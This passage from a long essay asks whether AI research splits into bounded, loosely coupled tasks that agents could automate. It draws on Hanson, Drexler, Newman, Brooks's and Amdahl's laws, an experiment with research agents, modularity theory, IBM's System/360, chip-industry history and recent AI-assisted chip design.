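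In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counts only three times in the last few million years when growth in the world's overall capacity suddenly and lastingly sped up: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors that affect growth came and went without causing such a jump. He attributes the three jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and says the gains spread more equally each time. He grants that AI systems able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor, but thinks one more factor is unlikely to cause another jump.

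Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls the resulting expectation weak. Yudkowsky complained that everyone in these debates picks a favourite historical comparison and refuses to leave it. Hanson answered that researchers should begin with concepts that economists have tested on real growth, and revise them once substantial self-improvement appears in AI.

Hanson also argues more broadly that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. One team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, meaning it came in a few large pieces. His *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compares fears of concentrated AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms.

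Hanson's argument is stronger against a single winning project than against general agents. Thousands of small improvements to data, chips and training methods, made by many different groups, can all go into the same general model. Deep learning developed through contributions from many laboratories, yet it replaced a wide range of specialised methods with one family of techniques.

### Drexler's reassessment after large language models

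Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. When he revisited the report in July 2023, he concluded that its abstract model still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that this generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to a particular role through further training or written instructions. He also expected the best general applications to use several models, even for tasks centred on language.

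Drexler argued in 2019 that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He later accepted that language models had significantly weakened this argument, though not decisively, and that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had believed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than groups of task-focused ones.

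His defence is reasonable, but it changes "specialised" from a limit on what a system can do to a limit on what its developers have asked and allowed it to do. A system trained only to tune hyperparameters cannot do much else. A general model instructed to tune them keeps all its other abilities, and its limits come from its instructions, permissions and budget.

### General models in limited sessions

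By 2026, general models had overtaken the narrow services that many readers understood Drexler's report to describe. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex jobs during its own development that, on the narrow-services view, would have needed several different systems. This supports Ngo's point about shared abilities and Shah's about the power of broad training. Smaller specialised models are still used where speed or cost matters most, but they no longer look like the main route to automating research.

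The work looks more like Drexler's forecast. A researcher typically gives a model a job, such as finding the cause of a failed run, and the session ends when the model returns a result or uses up its budget. Several copies can work on different jobs at once. They have the same abilities and many of the same weaknesses, but without a shared memory and plan they are not one agent pursuing one project.

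It is less clear why the sessions are limited. Developers may keep them short because research divides naturally into bounded tasks, as Drexler holds, or because models still lose track of long projects and make mistakes that people have to catch. If Drexler is right, laboratories will mostly run more sessions and combine their results as models become more reliable. They will instead give each agent longer and vaguer assignments if the critics are right, until agents also choose their next tasks.

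## The view that research does not divide cleanly into tasks

A laboratory has to split research into sessions and put the results back together, whether it relies on one general model or many specialised ones. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, thinks that this process loses something valuable. He accepts that AI can do more and more tasks, but in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from his newsletter Second Thoughts, he denies that doing all the tasks amounts to doing the project.

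### What a worker learns from a subtask

An engineer who finishes one part of a large program also learns from the work. Newman's examples are a slightly deeper understanding of the problem, a handy trick for testing similar code, and an insight about the data. Most of these lessons are too small to matter alone, but twenty of them may eventually lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If a laboratory gives each part to a separate agent and discards the agent's memory afterwards, the lessons don't accumulate.

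This view is a stronger objection to the claim that research tasks are loosely coupled than to the claim that they are bounded. Every subtask can have a clear end while the plan still depends on the lessons from all of them.

Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs, then called Writely, in about four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the entire system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011 to analyse log data, took roughly 100 person-years. Midway through, its largest customer left. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was the ability to process large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail, and it spent several years building on that. It is hard to attribute this decision to any item on a task list.

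AI research may be more like Writely. A commenter on Newman's post, who does research on language models, reported that the average project lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The commenter expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate projects that now take two or three researchers three to six months. Such projects require 0.5 to 1.5 person-years of work, which is about the size of Writely.

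But someone still has to fit many such projects into one model, and that job looks more like Scalyr. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches post-training (the training that follows pre-training) and recalls that it had two or three well-separated stages around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers now merge and reorder many intermediate versions of a model, and whole teams coordinate work that one or two people used to manage.

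One remedy is to keep the memories. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an older Second Thoughts post, Newman suggested that AI workers might share memories directly, and that a team could clone whichever worker had the crucial knowledge. No human team can do this. But cloning helps most when one agent knows what the others need. If fifty agents have each learned something different, copies of one agent contain only what that agent learned.

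Written logs can collect the lessons, as in the relay where one copy of a model passes a project to the next. But the reader must still work out which entries, perhaps out of thousands, should change the plan. Newman calls this skill context management and listed it among the skills AI systems lacked when he wrote.

### Steps that have to succeed together

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how agents were speeding up the company's own research, describes the series of steps behind each improvement. Researchers have to design the improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. Capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together", and a failure at any step can limit the whole process.

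If each of these five steps independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59 percent. Making one step perfect raises that overall chance to 66 percent, while raising each step's chance to 98 percent raises it to 90 percent. A tool that excels at one step therefore helps less than moderate improvements to all five.

The calculation assumes that one failure ruins the whole attempt, but a team that notices a failure can often repeat the step and lose only some time. A crashed program is easy to notice, but a team may complete several more steps before it finds out that an evaluation measures the wrong thing. Like Newman's argument, OpenAI's remark counts against loose coupling rather than boundedness.

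### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Those who already know the project have to spend time teaching the newcomers, who also have to coordinate with everyone else. If each of *n* people has to talk to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them, so five people have 10 links and fifty people have 1,225.

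AI agents avoid much of the teaching, because a copy of a well-briefed agent already knows what the original knew. The amount of coordination they need depends on how the laboratory organises them. If it divides fifty agents into ten teams of five and lets only the team leaders talk across teams, each team has 10 links and the leaders have 45 among themselves. That makes 145 links, compared with 1,225 if every agent talks to every other. This works only if most changes inside one team don't matter to the others, which is the loose coupling that Drexler assumes. When a team changes something that everyone depends on, such as the tokenizer, the leaders have to pass on a great deal of information or the other teams will discover the conflict later.

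A shared log reduces the number of links further, since every agent can write to one place and read from it, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading. If fifty agents each post one report a day, each agent has 49 to read. Agents read quickly, so they may cope with a volume that would overwhelm people.

In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the research group Epoch AI treats ways of coordinating parallel work as a technology that improves over time, with teams of AI agents as a recent example. Epoch AI thinks this technology has historically improved fast enough that a shortage of research inputs was usually the greater obstacle. That could change if automation makes research inputs grow very fast. Brooks's law is therefore a more serious problem for a laboratory that goes from 100 agents to 100,000 in a year than for one that has a decade to learn to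 manage them.

### Amdahl's law

The five-task release cycle, in which one slow task limited the gain to fivefold, is an instance of a rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In 1967 Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If a fraction *p* of any job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

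If a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80 days of that work tenfold, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the remaining 20 days would limit the gain to fivefold.

Newman used this rule against *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually speeds up AI research by as much as 2,000 times. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and little better or even worse at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, research can become at most 100 times faster.

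Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast defines its milestones by the AI's weakest relevant ability, so a "superhuman AI researcher" must beat people at whatever would otherwise be the slow step. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once such a system existed. But he said he might have to lengthen his estimate of how long it would take to build one. The hard activities are still as hard under this definition, so the delay they cause comes before the milestone.

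A more practical reply is that developers then try to automate the slow step. In the 100-day project, suppose that better tools later make half of the remaining 20 days' work ten times faster. The project then takes 8 + 1 + 10 = 19 days. That is 5.3 times faster than at the start, which exceeds the old limit of five, and the new limit is ten.

As Anthropic's Claude models wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, which the company calls a signature of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes. According to a retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

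Laboratories can also reorganise work so that the slow step is needed less often. If people can examine only ten results a day, agents could test 1,000 ideas and submit the ten most promising. But this works only if the agents can recognise a promising result, and that may be the skill in short supply.

Anthropic estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep doing that part at their present speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of about 11 when direction-setting makes up 9 percent of the work, 20 when it makes up 5 percent, and 100 when it makes up 1 percent. Even an 11-fold speedup would be a drastic change for a laboratory.

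### Lambert's brakes on progress inside laboratories

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2026, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction will cancel much of the gain from each improvement.

Part of the friction arises because the automated work is narrow. Agents do well at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error on test data, but users may not find the resulting model any more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. According to Lambert, more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

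He had seen hype about automation before. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people were excited about AutoML, which used automated searches to find network designs and settings, but it never changed his job. Drexler had cited research of this kind as evidence that the automation of AI R&D was under way. Both accounts can be right, since a tool may work well on its own task and still leave most of a researcher's work unchanged.

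Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress* shows how one part of the work can affect another. While developing Tülu 3, a post-training project, he and his colleagues found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. An agent told to improve only the mathematics score would have had little reason to try those examples.

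Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem soon. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so a hundredth agent may add little to what the first ten proposed.

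The last brake is organisational, since leaders decide which projects get computing power and Lambert doubts they would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to run their own experiments. He considers this brake minor, and it is probably the least dependable of the three, because leaders who feared losing to a rival could change their minds.

A commenter who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied to Lambert's 2025 essay. *AI 2027* already assumes that automating research engineering alone would speed up AI R&D only about fivefold, and the commenter expected closer to threefold. The larger gains require AI that also matches the best researchers at the messy parts, including work on data and the search for new approaches. The two sides therefore largely agree that faster coding is not enough, but disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the messy parts. Lambert now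 expects AI to take over choosing settings and running minor experiments, and to move from writing low-level code to deciding on architectures.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and how it performs on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of recursive improvement, but they think most evaluations cover only verifiable tasks.

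In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that if stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts of research that suit AI would do little for the overall pace. They allow that some kinds of progress may not be limited in this way, since making existing systems faster and cheaper is verifiable work and has gone quickly.

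Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw their evidence from an experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

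The agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But one agent, which had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, stopped exploring after five hours, when it had seen some basic positive results from the first method. The other rejected six approaches on weak evidence within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the more than 100 hours it had left.

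These two runs are a good example of how agents can complete the individual tasks of a research project and still produce a poor paper. Lost memories don't seem to be the main cause. A software fault forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agents lost some context each time, yet the papers were about equally poor. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Better logs would probably not have helped, because the agents already had the information they needed to change course. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only two runs, on different questions.

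The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But many of the same faults appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D.

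Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on research into open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on well-defined measures. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents that could not write an acceptable conference paper might still speed up that progress considerably.

The two kinds of task also become harder to tell apart as tasks get longer. In a comment reproduced in *Updates from Comments*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out that a coding project lasting months may be easy to check at the end but hard to check along the way. Training an agent to do it may then be nearly as difficult as training one to do open-ended work. Lifland therefore expects coding to be automated not much earlier than vaguer skills. That would narrow the chasm, partly because long coding projects would be harder to automate than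 they look.

Judgement could also become a target for automation. The AI reviewers in the experiment kept rejecting weak drafts, and a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could supply the scores for reinforcement learning. But both of the agents' papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

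## What hardware and software competition shows about separable projects

Drexler's main example of a large research effort made up of loosely coupled tasks was competition in hardware and software. It is a good test because computer makers have divided up their work since the 1960s. Their history mostly supports him, but someone first had to decide how the pieces would fit together, and the builders of the most advanced AI systems have begun designing some of those pieces jointly again.

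### Simon's watchmakers

The classic argument for dividing up complex work comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces if he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) of ten pieces each, but when interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

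Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time Tempus or Hora adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora completes about 90 percent of assemblies at the first attempt (0.99^10). If *q* is the chance of adding a piece without interruption, adding *n* pieces in a row takes an average of (*q*^(−*n*) − 1)/(1 − *q*) steps. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, which makes Hora roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's figure was about 4,000 because, to simplify, he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten take all ten.

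The advantage disappears when interruptions are rare. If the chance of an interruption at each step is 1 in 10,000, Tempus needs about 1,050 steps and Hora about 1,110, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make. Dividing work up adds steps, so it helps only if something often goes wrong or changes.

Simon described systems like Hora's watches as "nearly decomposable". In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it responds only to their overall behaviour. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and between rooms in days, so someone studying one room can ignore the others over an hour but not over a week.

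"Loosely coupled" can usefully mean that projects are separate enough for different teams to work on this year, even if they affect each other a great deal over ten years.

### Hidden decisions and design rules

Simon's argument leaves open where an engineer should draw the boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The first has one module for each step, such as reading the text, rearranging it and sorting it. Most of these modules depend on how the text is stored, so a programmer who changes the storage format must rewrite most of the program. In the second, one module handles storage and the others access the text through it, so the same change affects only that module.

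Parnas recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hiding each one inside its own module, a principle known as information hiding. Both versions of his program consist of bounded tasks, but only the second keeps them loosely coupled. To apply the principle, a team has to guess which decisions will change. That is easier for a storage format than for a research project, where the team may not yet know which of its assumptions are wrong.

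Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended the idea from programs to whole industries in *Design Rules* (2000). They distinguish hidden decisions, which concern only one module, from design rules, which everyone must know and obey. Design rules specify which modules exist, how they connect, and how to test whether a module works.

A design structure matrix shows the difference. A cross means that the part in the row depends on the part in the column. Here is a computer for which nobody has fixed any design rules:

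| | Processor | Disk drive | Printer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Processor** | – | × | × | × |
| **Disk drive** | × | – | × | × |
| **Printer** | × | × | – | × |
| **Program** | × | × | × | – |

Here is the same computer after someone has fixed them:

| | Design rules | Processor | Disk drive | Printer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design rules** | – | | | | |
| **Processor** | × | – | | | |
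| **Disk drive** | × | | – | | |
| **Printer** | × | | | – | |
| **Program** | × | | | | – |

The integrated design has 12 dependencies and the modular one has four. With 50 parts, the numbers would be 2,450 and 50. But each part of the modular design depends on the rules, so changing a rule may force changes in every part.

Baldwin and Clark also show why modularity speeds up improvement. Suppose a company redesigns its whole computer and keeps whichever version is better, old or new. If the change in quality is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain is about 0.4σ. Now suppose the computer consists of *m* independent, equally important modules. The change from redesigning each module has a standard deviation of σ/√*m*, and the company can keep the better version of each one. The expected gain is then *m* × 0.4σ/√*m*, or 0.4σ√*m*, so a computer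 with 25 modules gains five times as much from one round of redesign as a computer redesigned as a whole.

The calculation assumes that an improvement in one module is worth the same whatever happens in the others. It also leaves out the cost of writing the rules.

### IBM's System/360

Baldwin and Clark's main historical case is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. IBM had previously sold several families that could not run each other's programs, so customers who outgrew a machine often had to rewrite their software. The System/360's architects included Frederick Brooks and Gene Amdahl, whose laws describe two of the limits on dividing up work. In *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (1964), Amdahl, Gerrit Blaauw and Brooks used the word "architecture" for the machine as a programmer sees it, as distinct from how engineers build it. Every model had to have the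 same architecture, so engineers in Endicott, New York, could design the Model 30 while others in Hursley, England, designed the Model 40.

Outside companies could also build to these rules. By the late 1960s, companies such as Memorex and Telex were selling tape and disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines. Amdahl left IBM in 1970 to found his own company, which in 1975 delivered a mainframe that ran IBM's software. These projects were bounded and had an obvious test of success, since a customer could plug in the new device and see whether the old programs still ran. The competition also fits Drexler's idea of a tropism well, because nobody coordinated these companies, but together they made System/360 installations cheaper and better.

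IBM's architects had to choose the size of a byte, the format of instructions and the connections to other devices before separate teams could rely on them. This work was coupled because each choice affected all the machines. Even with these rules in place, not all the remaining work was separable, and OS/360, Brooks's operating system for these machines, was late.

Some of the rules later became obstacles. The architecture gave memory addresses 24 bits, which limited a program to 16 megabytes. By the early 1980s that was too little, and IBM had to extend the addresses while keeping old programs working. Its current mainframes can still run many programs written for the System/360. Building one disk drive is a bounded task, but maintaining the interface has gone on for more than sixty years. Drexler could divide that work into a series of bounded upgrades, though someone would still have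 to keep track of what earlier upgrades had committed IBM to support.

### One chip, many companies

The division of labour in chip-making goes further. A company that designs AI chips need not own a factory. Its engineers write register-transfer-level code, which describes how data moves through the circuits, and design software turns this into a layout of transistors and wires. Separate companies sell this software, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the major ones. A foundry such as TSMC then makes the chip with lithography machines, which project the layout's patterns onto silicon. ASML supplies the most advanced of these machines.

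This arrangement also depends on rules. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) gave designers simple limits on the width and spacing of wires, so they could design a chip without being experts in manufacturing. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to manufacture other companies' designs. Foundries now give designers far more detailed rules, and software checks each layout against them. A chip project therefore has a clear stopping point, called tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to be manufactured.

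Suppliers to the chip industry also had to be ready at the same time, which rules about wires could not ensure. A new generation of chips might need new lithography machines, lenses, light-sensitive chemicals and measuring instruments from different suppliers, and each product was useless without the others. From the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap that looked about 15 years ahead, and an international version ran until 2015. The roadmaps listed the chip dimensions and other properties the industry would need each year, and marked in red targets that nobody yet knew how to reach. A chemicals company could then start work on a product years before the machine that would use it existed.

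The roadmaps are evidence both for and against Drexler. They turned an open-ended race into many projects with targets and dates, which separate companies carried out. But the projects needed such elaborate coordination because they were not loosely coupled to begin with, and the industry had to keep working to make them so.

Even then, the hardest steps involved several companies and ran late. Extreme ultraviolet lithography reached volume production only around 2019, more than a decade later than planned in early roadmaps. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23 percent of ASML and to put about €1.4 billion into its research, because their own plans depended on it. The goal was bounded, in that everyone could recognise a working machine, but planners had no useful limit on how long it would take to build one.

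Written rules also leave out much of what people know, so a clearly bounded task can still be hard to automate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably automate chip research later than software research, because chip research often relies on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, requires physical experiments, and involves more varied tasks.

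Better tools can make software development less dependent on when the hardware is ready. AMD's engineers used emulators, which imitate a chip before it exists, to develop and test software for the MI455X AI chip well before the first silicon arrived. According to Synopsys (2026), which makes the emulators, this let AMD do more of its work in parallel and gave the chip's designers performance test results while they could still act on them. The software project therefore depended less on the chip's schedule, even though the two projects exchanged more information.

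### Chips, networks and models designed together

AI developers have strong reasons to cross these boundaries. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted a large language model to 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks called experts, and each of these layers sends each fragment of text to eight of them. The experts sit on different servers, and data moves about four times as fast between chips in one server as between servers. DeepSeek therefore divided the experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and allowed a fragment to use experts from at most four groups. This limit changes which experts a fragment can use, so the slower connections between servers affected what the model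 computes.

The engineers also trained the model with 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time. The H800 did not add these numbers precisely enough, so the engineers wrote code that regularly moved the partial sums to another part of the chip, which could add them more precisely. A model designer who knew only the hardware's official interface would have missed both opportunities.

This is good evidence of coupling, but DeepSeek could not redesign Nvidia's chip, so it changed the model instead. Zhao and colleagues then recommended changes for future hardware, including more precise addition and closer integration of the two kinds of network. Such changes take at least one chip generation. The teams can work separately within a generation, but they shape each other's designs over several generations, which is roughly what Simon meant by near-decomposability.

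Hardware and software are more closely connected when one company controls both. In June 2026, *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* introduced Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running language models. The chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their collaboration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that having its own chip would let the company "embed what we've learned from creating frontier models and products directly into the hardware". AMD says its partnership with OpenAI has moved from product collaboration to "full-stack co-design", and that the exchange has shaped its MI400 chips and now extends to the MI500.

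These are still projects with deadlines and finished products, so they count only slightly against the claim about boundedness, but more against the claim about loose coupling. They also weaken the competition between interchangeable parts that made the System/360 improve so quickly, because a chip built around one company's plans may suit other companies less well. AMD has partly avoided this by putting improvements into shared programming tools, where other customers can use them.

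Companies that never communicate may still design for the same architecture. Chip designers, programmers and model developers all expect most frontier models to be Transformers, so the Transformer works as an unofficial design rule. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. A promising alternative may therefore look poor until someone builds chips and software for it, and a bounded test on existing chips would not show whether it is better.

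### Whether improvements in algorithms add up

Baldwin and Clark's calculation assumed that the gains from separate modules simply add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption about algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that yield the same capability from less computation. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

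Researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. If the gains were independent, they would multiply, so two changes that each halved the computation would together cut it to a quarter. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but combining the changes gave a 7.9-fold improvement. That is 3.0 doublings instead of 4.4, or about two thirds of the predicted number.

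This is what one would expect from projects that are only partly separable. Different people can develop the components, and the results improve the same model, but some components fix the same problem. A laboratory that rewards each team for its gain in isolation will therefore overestimate its total progress.

The study found a larger dependence on scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers was a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, in which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent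 of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

At least in pre-training, this counts against Hanson's view that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, but the evidence is limited. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The study included no experiments on training data, and it left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. It counted calculations, so it missed methods that make the same calculations run faster on a particular chip.

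The two large advances were bounded projects. Eight researchers developed the original Transformer, and the larger version in their 2017 paper trained in three and a half days on eight chips. So the study is evidence against the view that progress is the sum of many independent contributions, but it doesn't show that progress needs open-ended tasks.

A laboratory that runs bounded experiments on small models may reject the ideas that matter most, because their advantage appears only at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. An agent could finish 1,000 small tests, each with a clear result, and draw the wrong conclusion from all of them. Someone therefore has to choose which ideas to test at a much larger scale before there is evidence that they work there.

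### More researchers for the same progress

Loosely coupled projects can become harder even if the division of labour works well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014 this number was about 18 times its 1971 level, but the rate of doubling had stayed roughly constant, so each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

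The study can't separate how much of this decline came from the difficulty of coordinating more people and how much came from the physics of smaller transistors. It does show that research can have diminishing returns even when it is divided into separate projects. The first engineers to shrink a transistor could use visible light and fairly simple chemistry. Later engineers also worked on bounded tasks, but those tasks were much more expensive.

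The same numbers also show large returns to research. Over those 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. Forethought gives about the same ratio for hardware research and computation per dollar. Growth models are needed to judge whether returns like these would let AI research accelerate. For Drexler's claim, it matters that the tendency towards better technology was strong but needed ever more people to sustain it. Automation could supply the labour if machines can do both the easier and the harder tasks.

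### AI systems that improve chips and software

Machines have begun to do some of this work. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system works only on problems for which someone can write such a test.

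AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also achieved a 23 percent speedup of a kernel used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. Engineers checked that the circuit was correct, though the software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

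AlphaEvolve is probably the clearest example from 2025 of Drexler's recursive improvement. It helped speed up the training of its own successors by working on ordinary bounded tasks, without altering itself. But the faster kernel reduced Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Separating a task well makes it easy to improve without disturbing anything else, but it also means that the improvement may do little for the whole system.

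By late 2026 the systems could handle larger pieces of chip design. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño and that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the models improved the design of AMD's next flagship AI chip by 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, and also helped with AMD's new processors. Ferreira adds that a year's worth of chip development took less than five months.

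OpenAI also had its models improve processor cores based on RISC-V, and design one from a specification. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor must support, so it plays the same role as the System/360 architecture. Designing a RISC-V core is a large but bounded task. The model implements an interface that other people settled years ago, programs can check whether the core meets the standard, and engineers can measure its speed and size.

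Amdahl's law applies here too, because designing a chip faster does not speed up making and testing it. If those steps take six months, cutting the design time from 12 months to five makes the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast. Engineers would probably respond by trying more designs, since each one would take less time.

AI systems depend on stable interfaces as well. The main obstacles listed in the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a meeting of chip and AI researchers, include a shortage of good training data and the difficulty of adapting AI models to new designs and to changes in the design software. A model that has learned a task may need further training when the rules around that task change.

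If agents succeed, the division of labour could also become less useful. In *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design*, Starr describes chip development at AMD as spread across specialised teams, and expects agents to improve optimisation across their fields. Companies accept the inefficiency of fixed interfaces partly because people find it hard to coordinate everything at once. If agents make that coordination easy, a company may prefer to redesign the model, the chip and the network together, as Tempus would, and to give the whole job to one system. The design work would still end at tape-out, but it would no longer be divided into separate projects.

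## How much of AI research consists of bounded tasks

Industrial history shows that companies can make much of their research separable if they work at it, but not how much of today's AI research consists of bounded tasks. Drexler wrote that most of it does, but he didn't count. Better evidence appeared in 2026, when Epoch AI published a list of AI research tasks and two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported how much of their own work agents were doing. None of the three set out to measure boundedness, so this evidence is indirect.

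### A task list for AI research

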